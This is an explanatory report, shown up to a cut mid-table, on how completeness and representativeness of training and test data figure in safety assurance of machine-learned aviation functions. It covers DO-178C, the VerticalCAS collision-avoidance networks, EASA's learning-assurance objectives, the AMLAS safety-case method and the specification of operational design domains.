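# Completeness and representativeness of training and test data in the safety assurance of machine learning

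## Why the case for a learned aircraft function rests on its data

A data set used to develop and test a machine-learned function is complete when it contains examples from every part of the conditions it has to cover. It is representative when those conditions appear in it in about the same proportions as in operation. Both properties now matter to safety assurance, the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, because a developer who trains a function on examples has no detailed design to show instead.

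In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, expects developers to carry out what it calls learning assurance. This is the planned work of showing, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component, requires similar evidence. Both approaches are hard to understand without knowing how regulators treat ordinary software.

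### Ordinary airborne software

DO-178C is the standard for software on commercial aircraft. Its predecessor, DO-178B, was the main route to regulatory approval for about two decades (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). DO-178C appeared in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013.

A developer of aircraft software starts from what the system must do and refines that in steps. High-level requirements state what the software has to achieve. Low-level requirements state how, often in pseudo-code or formulae, so that a programmer can write the code without guessing. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) explains that assurance of the high-level requirements may be enough at Level D.

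Every requirement must be traceable. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes links from each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the results. An auditor can follow these links in either direction to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

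Testers write tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs, and then measure which parts of the code the tests executed, which is called structural coverage. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level A they must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a line of code might raise an alert if two aircraft are converging and less than 25 seconds apart. One test with both conditions true executes the line, but Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

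If some code remains unexecuted, the developer can investigate whether a test or requirement may be missing, or whether the code should be there at all. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the usual remedy, adding requirements-based tests until they exercise the whole structure. According to a research report sponsored by the FAA, the US regulator, structural coverage objectively measures how complete the requirements-based tests are and supports the claim that the software has no unintended function. So completeness already had a meaning in aviation software, as a property of tests that was measured against the code.

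### VerticalCAS

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) released VerticalCAS, a small collision-avoidance function, as open-source software. It advises the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, how to avoid another, the intruder. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, which they define as separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally.

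The function takes five inputs that describe an encounter: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time left until the two lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second, it issues one of nine advisories: "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", or one of six instructions to climb or descend at at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function as a case study for EASA's guidance and defines the time input as time to the closest point of approach.

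Stefani and colleagues present VerticalCAS as a system under development to succeed the equipment now on airliners, but Julian and Kochenderfer call it a notional example inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the actual successor family. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes its collision-avoidance networks as only loosely inspired by ACAS X. Findings about VerticalCAS are therefore best read as findings about methods of assurance, not about certified equipment.

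Julian and Kochenderfer divided the range of each input into steps, which gave 36.4 million encounter states. For every state they computed a score for each advisory, using a model of how the aircraft move and penalties for near collisions and needless alerts. The advisory with the highest score is the correct one. The resulting table takes up 1.22 gigabytes, which is awkward for certified avionics hardware with little memory, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it. Each of the nine networks covers one previous advisory and assumes that the intruder flies level, which leaves three inputs. Together they take up 103 kilobytes, though the table is larger partly because it also covers climbing and descending intruders. The networks give the correct advisory 94.9% of the time.

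### Data in place of requirements

If a developer took these networks through DO-178C, the high-level requirement to prevent near collisions without needless alerts would still apply. The code is a short routine that, for each layer, multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. A handful of encounters would execute every line and bring structural coverage to 100%, but the developer would have learned almost nothing about the advice the networks give in other encounters. Whether a network is safe depends on some 26,000 weights and biases, which no requirement mentions.

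Durand and colleagues give two reasons why a network's parameters are hard to trace to requirements. Large models have millions of parameters, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so nobody can follow the effect of a single parameter on the output. The parameters also come from fitting examples in training, whereas an engineer derives a yaw controller from physics or a requirement. Durand and colleagues conclude that tracing a parameter to a requirement requires mapping the data to the requirement. VerticalCAS is small enough to avoid much of the first problem, but the second applies to it in full.

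Luettig and colleagues report that studies have found counting the neurons exercised in testing to be a poor substitute for structural coverage based on lines of code, because exercising neurons does not cover behaviour in the way that exercising code does. They consider how to measure sufficient testing of a learned function an open question.

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argue that training data take the place of low-level requirements (LLR) when nobody writes any. Because the data determine how the trained algorithm behaves, they can count as "an abstract form of the LLR". The checks that DO-178C prescribes for low-level requirements should therefore have counterparts for training data, and Banks and Ashmore work these out.

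| Check on low-level requirements | Counterpart for training data |
|---|---|
| Comply with the high-level requirements | Are sufficient; address normal and robustness behaviour |
| Are accurate and consistent | Are correct in syntax and meaning; are self-consistent |
| Are compatible with the target computer | Are compatible with the target computer |
| Are verifiable | Are verifiable |
| Conform to standards | Conform to standards |
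| Are traceable | Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| Are algorithmically correct | Relate to that intent; contain no bias; are correct in syntax and meaning |

Completeness and representativeness both appear here under other names. Banks and Ashmore use "sufficiency" to mean diversity as well as quantity, and they single out sparse areas of the data as a concern, so their term is close to completeness. EASA defines bias in data as a failure to represent the population under study. Banks and Ashmore add that their mapping suggests the nine areas are necessary but does not show that they are sufficient.

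The analogy between training data and low-level requirements is useful but imperfect, as the paper that draws it partly acknowledges when it says that behaviour depends on the data combined with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. A low-level requirement specifies what the software must do for a whole class of inputs, whereas a training example specifies the desired output for one input and leaves the outputs for other inputs to depend on how the network generalises. Omissions are also harder to find in data. A reviewer can see that a requirement omits sensor failure by reading it, but to discover that a million recorded landings include no sensor failure, the reviewer has to know to search for it.

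### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their data into three sets. Under EASA's definitions, they use the training set to establish the model's behaviour, the validation set to tune settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers, and the test set to assess the finished model's performance. The test set must be independent of the training set. (Aviation engineers also use "validation" in an unrelated sense, for checking that requirements are the right ones.) Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate quality or certification team hold the test set, which they call the certification set. Developers then never see it, so a good score cannot come from fitting the model to the test.

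If training data take the place of low-level requirements, test data take the place of requirements-based tests. Both usually come from the same collection effort, so a condition it missed will be absent from both and won't lower the test score. Luettig and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the colour of an LED from its electrical response, and it scored perfectly on the training and validation data. Its accuracy fell to 83.3% on artificially aged LEDs. When they connected motors, or nothing, it still assigned an LED colour every time, mostly with complete confidence.

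### The operational domain and the operational design domain

Whether a condition is missing from the data depends on what the data had to cover, which EASA describes at two levels. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system has to work as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to the AI/ML constituent, the part of the system that contains the trained model and its data preparation and output processing. The ODD lists parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them. It usually refines the OD. It can add parameters that have no meaning at system level, such as the contrast of a camera image, and its ranges can be narrower than the OD's or, in exceptional cases, wider.

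The LED classifier's OD specifies four colours from one manufacturer, electrical limits, and ranges of temperature (10 to 60°C), humidity and air pressure. The ODD stated by Luettig and colleagues keeps only the known LED types and the electrical limits. When they later took measurements at different temperatures, the classifier misclassified some yellow LEDs at the higher temperatures. A data set could have covered this ODD completely without including any measurements at those temperatures.

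For VerticalCAS, the OD includes pilot delay and sensor error, neither of which is an input to the networks. Stefani and colleagues take the five inputs as the ODD, but their ranges differ from those of the original table. Julian and Kochenderfer allow relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet either way and times of up to 40 seconds, while Stefani and colleagues use 1,500 feet and 60 seconds. Data that cover only the first domain would miss the range from 40 to 60 seconds in the second, so a claim of completeness means little without a stated ODD.

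### One property without the other

Banks and Ashmore illustrate their argument with a fictional drone that uses its accelerometers, altimeter and airspeed to detect whether it has landed on an unprepared strip. Suppose its operator expects 90% of landings on grass, 9% on gravel and 1% on snow, and the developer must supply at least 50 landings on each surface. Suppose also that the detector fails on one in ten snow landings but never on grass or gravel.

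A test set of 1,000 landings from routine flying contains about 900 on grass, 90 on gravel and 10 on snow. It is representative of routine flying but incomplete, because it has 40 fewer snow landings than the 50 required. If the function fails on one snow landing in ten, the chance that all ten in the test set go well is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the developer could easily see a perfect score and miss the fault.

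A set of 300 landings, 100 on each surface, is complete and will almost certainly expose the fault, with about ten failures on snow. But it is far from representative. Ten failures in 300 landings give an estimated failure rate of 3.3%, when the rate in operation would be 0.1%. If the operator's forecast is right, the developer can correct this by weighting the result for each surface by its expected share of landings, but weighting cannot make up for landings that are missing from the data.

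### The W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to implementation and back up through verification. For learned functions, EASA uses a W-shaped process, which it first presented with the company Daedalean in a joint report in 2020. In the first V, the team trains and verifies a model until it performs well enough. In the second, the team converts the trained model into a form that runs on the target hardware and verifies it again. Developers specify the data at the start of the first V, among the requirements for the AI/ML constituent and alongside the ODD. They verify the data in the next step, data management, which covers collection, labelling, preparation and division into the three sets. Developers use the test set twice, on the trained model and on the implemented one. EASA also asks for a data verification step to confirm that the ODD and the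 data sets were appropriate. Luettig and colleagues say they lack a reliable method for meeting this objective, because it is hard to say how much data is enough.

Even a true claim that the training data are complete can leave a function's behaviour uncertain, as VerticalCAS shows under unusually favourable conditions. Banks and Ashmore remark that machine learning is arguably inappropriate for safety-related work if developers can specify the exact behaviour they want. For VerticalCAS they can, because Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks on a table that specifies the behaviour at every point on a grid of inputs. For level intruders, a claim that the training data were complete with respect to that grid would be true, yet the networks' outputs still differ from the table about one time in twenty. Julian and Kochenderfer say that these differences may or may not affect performance,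 and that simulation cannot determine this for all encounters, because it checks only a finite number of them while a network produces an output at every point in between. Stefani and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own coverage measure, which shows that a region was tested but not whether the model behaves correctly there. Anyone assessing a data-coverage claim therefore has to ask both whether it is true and what it implies about the function's behaviour.

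## What EASA guidance and AMLAS require

EASA sets out what it expects of a developer's data in Issue 02 of its concept paper (6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). The paper consists largely of numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. For many of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. The paper is not binding, and EASA says that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. However, EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, so an applicant may face the objectives well before they become rules.

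Four objectives matter most for data coverage. The applicant specifies the data requirements (DA-04), checks the data against them throughout preparation (DM-07), and then confirms that the test data cover the ODD (DM-08) and that testing of the trained model is complete (LM-16).

### EASA's definitions

EASA counts a data set as complete when it covers all of the ODD as thoroughly as the data quality requirements specify. The applicant writes those requirements, so completeness depends on them as well as on the data. Suppose an applicant splits the range of each ODD parameter into intervals, which divides the ODD into a grid of bins. A data set with one sample in every bin is complete if the requirement is one sample per bin, and incomplete if the requirement is 100.

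EASA defines representativeness by comparing the distribution of a data set's main characteristics with the space of inputs that the application will receive in operation. This definition is loose, because a space of possible inputs has no distribution until someone supplies one. The ODD can supply one, since it specifies a distribution for each parameter. Under DM-07, EASA describes representative data as sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". The word "uniformly" could mislead an applicant, because a uniform sample of the drone landings discussed earlier would contain as many on snow as on grass, although the operator expected snow to be rare. The words in parentheses have to take priority, or the means of compliance would contradict the definition.

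EASA also defines several kinds of unusual data. An edge case is rare on one parameter, and a corner case is rare on at least two at once. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one parameter. An inlier is an error that looks like valid data, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit in a column of Celsius values. A novelty is harder to detect because it lies inside the ODD as the applicant described it, but would lie outside if the description included a parameter the applicant left out. The aged LEDs that Luettig and colleagues showed their classifier are novelties by this definition. The classifier's ODD had no parameter for age, so measuring coverage against it could not have revealed the problem.

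### Writing the data requirements: DA-04

Under DA-04 the applicant captures requirements for all the data that go into training, testing and verification. They have to address at least:

- relevance to the intended use
- the ability to determine where the data came from
- the annotation process
- format, accuracy and resolution
- traceability from origin to final use
- protection against corruption in storage, processing and transmission
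- completeness and representativeness
- the level of independence between the training, validation and test sets

EASA's starting point is ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. EASA expects the applicant to characterise the data separately for each ODD parameter, so a general statement that the data are of good quality would not be enough.

EASA's objective lists relevance separately from completeness and representativeness, but in the list of means of compliance, EASA explains relevance as "completeness and representativeness". Data can probably be complete and representative without being relevant. For example, images from a camera mounted at the wrong height could cover every weather condition in the right proportions and still be of little use. An applicant who reads only the means of compliance might miss this distinction.

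Two notes extend the objective. Representativeness includes diversity among end users where it matters to the system, such as users' accents in speech recognition. When data come from an outside supplier, the applicant may treat a later stage of the pipeline as the data's origin if it explains how the supplier managed the data up to that stage.

### Checking the data: DM-07

The applicant checks the data throughout data management. EASA regards assessing completeness and representativeness as a prerequisite for good performance on unseen data, and it wants particular attention paid to both properties in each of the three data sets.

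To assess completeness, the applicant reviews the data sets against the requirements and the ODD. EASA suggests counting the samples in each bin as one method. It bases its wider advice on MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, and concludes that applicants have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually extensive expert judgement. When EASA wrote Issue 02, it expected MLEAP's final report to supply further means of compliance. It has since published that report, by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. EASA describes one of the project's products as a grid for selecting methods to assess completeness and representativeness. Such a grid does not in itself determine what result is good enough.

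Under DM-07-2, EASA's means of compliance for representativeness, the applicant should set requirements for selecting and verifying a technique before choosing one. EASA includes this rule to avoid after-the-fact justification and confirmation bias. A team that runs five statistical tests and reports only the one its data pass has given very little evidence that the data are representative.

Statistical tests of fit may be enough for parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. EASA warns that such parameters may be too shallow to describe whole images, because nobody can list every possible background. For example, a set of runway photographs could closely match the expected altitudes and times of day but come from only four airports.

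DM-07 also covers accuracy and traceability. EASA lists sensor bias, reliance on a single source, annotation mistakes and the removal of presumed outliers among the errors to look for. Removing presumed outliers can make the data less complete, because a rare but genuine case often looks like an error, and a later coverage check may not find the gap. Every operation on the data should be reproducible, so that an assessor can trace the finished set back to its source.

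### Independence between data sets: DM-07-5

For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the training or validation sets. EASA's definition of independence also requires "a certain level of statistical independence". Recorded data can meet the first condition and fail the second. If an applicant films one landing and puts alternate frames into the training and test sets, the sets share no data points, but each test frame is almost identical to a training frame. The test score would then be weak evidence of how the model performs on a new landing.

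EASA prefers the test set to come from real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope. It makes one exception for surrogate models, which approximate the behaviour of a more complex system and may be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity model. The VerticalCAS networks arguably fall under this exception, since Julian and Kochenderfer trained them to reproduce a computed table.

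A test set can also lose its independence if the team changes the data or the model in response to a weakness the test revealed. EASA notes that the test set may then no longer be valid and that the applicant may need a new one. The cost of collecting data therefore depends partly on how many failed tests the team expects.

### Covering the ODD and its combinations: DM-08 and LM-16

DM-08 and LM-16 belong to a step that EASA calls "verification of verification", in which the applicant confirms that it carried out the earlier checks properly. Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that it identified the input space correctly, reassesses the ODD, and checks all three data sets against their requirements. It also confirms that the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". The applicant may notice a missing parameter, such as the age of an LED,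 when it reassesses the ODD, but the means of compliance includes no technique for finding one.

A single test set can need to be very large to have both properties. In the drone example, where 1% of landings are on snow, a test set that keeps the operational proportions would need about 5,000 landings to contain the required 50 on snow. Rarer conditions would need even larger sets, and EASA does not say in DM-08 whether an applicant may use a separate test set for each property.

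LM-16 concerns tests of the trained model. The applicant confirms, among other things, that its performance evaluation covers "all pairs of ODD parameters" and that its stability checks cover the whole ODD. (A model is stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output.) Under objective IMP-12, the applicant confirms the same coverage of pairs for the complete AI/ML constituent.

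Covering every pair of parameters is a much weaker condition than covering every combination of all the parameters. A function with five parameters, each divided into nine intervals, has ten pairs of parameters and 81 combinations of intervals for each pair, or 810 in all. Each sample covers ten of these, one for each pair, so 81 well-chosen samples are enough to cover them all. The full grid has 59,049 bins, and those 81 samples would leave more than 99.8% of them empty. A fault that appears only when three parameters take particular values together could easily go undetected. EASA does not say whether covering a pair means testing every combination of its intervals, as assumed here, or something less, so the applicant has to state its own interpretation.

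### How the demands vary with criticality

EASA adjusts its objectives according to the AI level and the assurance level. The AI level reflects how far the system goes beyond assisting a person (Level 1) towards working with one as a team (Level 2). The assurance level reflects the harm that a failure could do. The two are largely separate, so a system that only assists a pilot can still be safety-critical. Depending on the assurance level, the applicant should satisfy an objective with independence, should satisfy it without independence, or may decide whether to satisfy it. Independence means that someone other than the developer makes the assessment.

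Data requirements may also become stricter as the assurance level rises. In EASA's example, applicants should apply the definition of independence between data sets strictly at higher criticality, but for a low-criticality function they could accept some overlap between the test set and the training and validation sets.

EASA will initially refuse applications whose AI/ML constituents include airborne items at Level A or B, because it has limited experience and lacks means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. It also rules out lowering the assurance level of an item inside an AI/ML constituent. For now, EASA would therefore refuse a learned collision-avoidance function assessed at Level B, even if its data had perfect coverage.

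An applicant that can't fully meet a learning-assurance objective can compensate with what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor on the function's output and a conventional backup system. This doesn't make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

### No numerical threshold

None of the four objectives gives a number, whether for how many samples a bin needs, what share of bins may stay empty, or how closely two distributions must match. For the training and model robustness metrics, EASA says that the applicant defines and documents acceptable levels, which generally depend on the use case.

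There is a good argument for leaving out a numerical coverage threshold, because it would mean little without a rule for drawing the bins. An applicant could pass by drawing fewer, larger bins, and no single rule would suit both the five inputs of VerticalCAS and a camera image with millions of pixels. But leaving it out lets applicants set their own pass mark, and an applicant that struggles to collect data from landings in snow has an obvious reason to require less of it.

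DA-07 provides some protection, because the applicant has to validate its data requirements as well as write them, and EASA expects subject experts to review the ODD's parameters and ranges. An assessor can also ask when the applicant set each threshold. A threshold set before data collection, for a safety reason, is far stronger evidence than one that falls just below what the applicant collected.

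### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. EASA says it proposes detailed specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which contains Article 10 on data. The notice covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for each aviation domain.

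Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting EASA's responses. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology and lists data governance among them. This suggests, though it does not prove, that detailed methods for checking data will remain in guidance and industry standards.

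EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which EASA describes as advanced automation. EASA's announcement mentions no change to the data objectives of Issue 02. While both versions are in circulation, an applicant would be wise to cite both the issue and the number of each objective.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing the industry standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents on use cases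 and supporting information have a target date of June 2027.

The delay particularly affects data requirements, because EASA expects to refine its means of compliance for DA-04 as this standard progresses. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes its approach as a cornerstone of the joint committee's guidance. In this approach, developers sort data into categories, which they use to identify possible effects on the surrounding system and the assurance activities needed to control them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also helps fill the gap by setting out processes for specifying the OD and ODD and demonstrating them on collision avoidance.

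### The six stages of AMLAS

Meeting all of EASA's data objectives gives a developer evidence, but not necessarily an argument that connects it to safety. AMLAS is a method for building that argument, called a safety case. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives 2022 as the launch date and lists applications including wildfire detection by satellite and SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The most recent full account is *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), who designed the method mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, and not for large language models.

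AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development:

1. Define the scope: what the component does, where it will operate, and which of the system's safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Translate those into machine-learning safety requirements, covering at least performance and robustness.
3. Specify, generate and check the data.
4. Train candidate models, test them and select one.
5. Verify the selected model on data that played no part in its development.
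6. Show that the component still meets the requirements once it is part of the complete system.

Findings at one stage can send developers back to an earlier one. If verification fails in fog, for example, they may have to revise the robustness requirements and collect more foggy images.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. In the first stage, they require the component to detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames where the sign is within 80 metres. In the second, they turn this and two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure of object detection. The component has to reach that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data requirements come from this list of conditions, so each can be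 traced back to a hazard on the road.

### The data stage, step by step

Developers first write data requirements and a report justifying them. In the report, they must explain why data that meet these requirements would be sufficient to develop a model that meets the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues say the justification may take expert review and statistical analysis.

Next, the developers generate three data sets. Development data include what EASA calls the training and validation sets. The development team uses internal test data to assess candidate models, and may do so repeatedly. Verification data stay separate until the team considers a model fit for release. Paterson and colleagues consider it crucial to collect and manage verification data independently of development. A data generation log records how the developers collected, processed and augmented the data, and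 why.

Developers then validate the data by checking each set against the requirements. AMLAS allows discrepancies if developers justify them and record the justification with the results. For example, a set may lack cases of a child running in front of a fast car because nobody can stage them safely. Finally, developers assemble the data argument.

The data requirements address four properties, and the stop-sign example has at least one requirement for each. *Relevance* is how well the data match the operating environment and the system's architecture. Paterson and colleagues require the images to be sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera and to show signs that appear on UK roads. Their images come from a different camera, which they justify by its comparable performance and identical resolution. The images also come from Germany, so the developers remove those with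 signs that the UK does not use. This satisfies the requirement as written, but the data still lack any UK signs that are absent from German roads.

*Completeness* is how far the data reflect the conditions in the robustness requirements, for every class of object. The data must include samples for each viable combination of the listed features. With four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage, there are 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. This does not show that the requirement is met, because it concerns only one feature. A data set can include every level of rain and every level of fog but no image with both heavy rain and thick fog. The developers have already recorded which features each image contains, so they could count the combinations in the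 data, and an assessor should ask to see that count.

*Accuracy* concerns errors and variation introduced by collection, processing and labelling. Each box a labeller draws must contain the entire stop sign, even if something partly hides it. The evidence is that the labellers received training and the developers checked a random sample of the boxes.

*Balance* concerns the number of samples in each class. The data must contain an equal number for every sign in the Highway Code, the UK's official road rules. Warning signs for some kinds of wildlife are too rare, so the developers merge them into one class, and they discard some of the many speed-limit samples. Merging the wildlife signs is harmless only if no safety requirement depends on telling them apart, and the developers should state this in the justification.

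### How the data argument is built

AMLAS presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety case. It breaks a claim down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Developers start from a template, or argument pattern, and fill in the details of their own component. For data, the pattern has the following structure:

- The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
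  - The data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that meets the safety requirements. The evidence is the justification report.
  - The data meet the data requirements. This claim divides into four, one for each property, and the evidence for each is the corresponding validation result.

The data requirements and the three data sets are context for the top claim, and the generation log is context for the claim that the data meet their requirements. Developers also have to justify their choice of properties. If they believe a fifth property matters, such as how recent the data are, they should add it.

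The first supporting claim is rightly modest, because sufficient data only make a safe model *possible*. The learning and verification stages address whether the team has produced one. A safety case that goes straight from "the data are complete" to "the function is safe" omits those two stages.

Validation checks the data only against the stated requirements, so it cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong or missing. If the list of features omits snow, for example, the data can pass all four checks without a single snowy image. Only the justification report addresses whether the requirements are the right ones, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny from an assessor as the coverage figures.

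### Where the same word means different things

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a third set of terms. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. Article 10 applies to aircraft only indirectly, through the European Commission, which must take the requirements of that part of the Act into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components.

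| Term | EASA, Issue 02 | AMLAS | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Covers the whole ODD, to the extent that the data requirements specify | Includes the identified features of concern for every class | Complete to the best extent possible for the intended purpose; no ODD |
| Representativeness | Has a distribution similar to that of the actual inputs | Not a separate property; part of relevance | "Sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties, where applicable, for the people concerned |
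| Relevance | Supports the intended use; in one place, the same as completeness and representativeness | Matches the operating environment and the system's architecture | Required but not defined |
| Balance | Not a separate data requirement | Has enough samples of each class, ideally equal numbers | Not a separate requirement; providers examine data for bias |
| Accuracy | Values agree with the true values | Errors and variation stay within limits that safety allows | Free of errors to the best extent possible |
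| Final test data | Cover the whole ODD; complete and representative | Over-represent difficult cases; need not be complete or balanced | Same properties as training data, which several sets may meet in combination |

Because the Act emphasizes people, completeness can seem to mean coverage of people. *Data completeness*, a guide from the vendor Standard Intelligence, interprets Article 10 as calling for data on the full range of persons and groups a system will be used on. This makes sense for a recruitment tool, but VerticalCAS takes no information about people as input. For an aircraft function, the closest equivalent is EASA's note on diversity among end users.

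Balance and representativeness often conflict. When the stop-sign developers discarded speed-limit signs to equalise the classes, they made the data more balanced by AMLAS's measure but less representative by EASA's, because the class proportions moved away from those on real roads. Anyone who claims that the data are "balanced and representative" therefore needs to explain what each word means, and preferably which data set it describes.

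The most serious conflict is over the final test. EASA expects the test set to be complete and representative, whereas Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be complete or balanced. They want those data to be realistic but difficult, and collected by people trying to make the model fail. There is also some tension within AMLAS, because its top claim about data sufficiency covers all three sets, including the verification data. Developers can resolve this tension by writing separate data requirements for each set.

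A developer who wants to satisfy both can keep two independent test sets, one that covers the ODD in operational proportions and one made up of hard cases. The hard cases can reveal faults that the first set is too small to expose. The developer should keep the two sets of results separate, because pooling them would give a failure rate that matches neither normal operation nor the difficult conditions.

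## Describing the operating domain and writing data requirements

Every coverage figure is a fraction of the ODD, so how a developer writes the ODD matters at least as much as how carefully anyone later counts samples against it.

### Narrowing the OD to the ODD

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* demonstrates the narrowing on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that combines a version of VerticalCAS with HCAS, which advises on turns. The OD is a table in which each row lists an attribute, its range and unit, and whether the condition is included or excluded. The table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute, and excludes adverse weather. Any attribute missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developer has to validate that assumption.

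To produce each constituent's ODD, developers work through the table and then add to it:

1. Keep the attributes that matter to the constituent's task. VerticalCAS drops latitude and longitude, because a vertical conflict is the same anywhere, but keeps flight rules, because they affect how aircraft behave and therefore which encounters are common.
2. Convert each attribute to the form that the constituent receives. VerticalCAS needs the difference between two altitudes. Two aircraft moving in opposite directions at 5,000 feet per minute change that difference by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest time in the ODD, so the range becomes 10,000 feet either way.
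3. Add the properties of the sensors. Positions come from GPS, whose error the team assumes to be zero.
4. Look for influences that the OD lacks. A diagram of everything involved in an encounter brought up the pilot's reaction time, which the team sets to zero seconds, as earlier research had done.
5. Search standards and existing data sets for further attributes, then ask subject experts to review the result.

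The 10,000-foot limit on relative altitude is the third one published for much the same function. Data covering only the narrowest published range, 1,500 feet above or below, would leave 85% of the 10,000-foot range without data.

The two parameters fixed at zero deserve an assessor's attention. Any data set covers a parameter that can take only one value, so an unrealistic constant, such as a pilot reaction time of zero seconds, never lowers the coverage figure.

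The ODD tables include the ranges and distributions that EASA asks for. They also have a column for the source of each parameter, meaning the component that supplies its value, and this information helps developers trace errors. Some conditions, such as the weather in a camera image, reach the model only indirectly. Data collectors still have to record these conditions, because otherwise nobody can check whether the data cover them.

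In the PYCASX tables, the distribution column is filled in only for constants. The stated reason is that the other distributions depend on data the team has yet to collect. Collecting the data before specifying the distribution is risky, because if a developer takes the distribution from the data set, the data will be representative by definition. It would be safer to take the distribution from an independent source, such as traffic records, before collection starts.

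This table format can't express dependence between parameters. For example, flight rules may restrict the range of another parameter, but the table can show only the widest range of each. A coverage count would then require samples of combinations that never occur. Until the format improves, developers could write these dependencies as separate rules beside the table.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* groups parameters into environmental conditions, operational limits and system health. These groups can help find rows missing from a parameter table. System health includes wear and failed sensors, which a list built from weather and geometry can easily leave out. The PYCASX tables have no row for failed equipment.

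### Sorting data by their place in the ODD

The same paper sorts data into largely the same categories as EASA and illustrates them with an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft may fly. Speed is given as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. In the example, a learned constituent handles take-off, so its ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they give the model inside the constituent a smaller ODD that starts at 0 feet.

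The examples below are points relative to the model's ODD.

| Category | Example | Demand on the data | Demand on the surrounding system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal: correct data in the interior | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Use in training and testing; the model has to generalise to unseen nominal points | Monitor for drift and for regions of poor performance |
| Edge case: exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Show that the model behaves correctly | Monitor extreme values; switch to another function if necessary |
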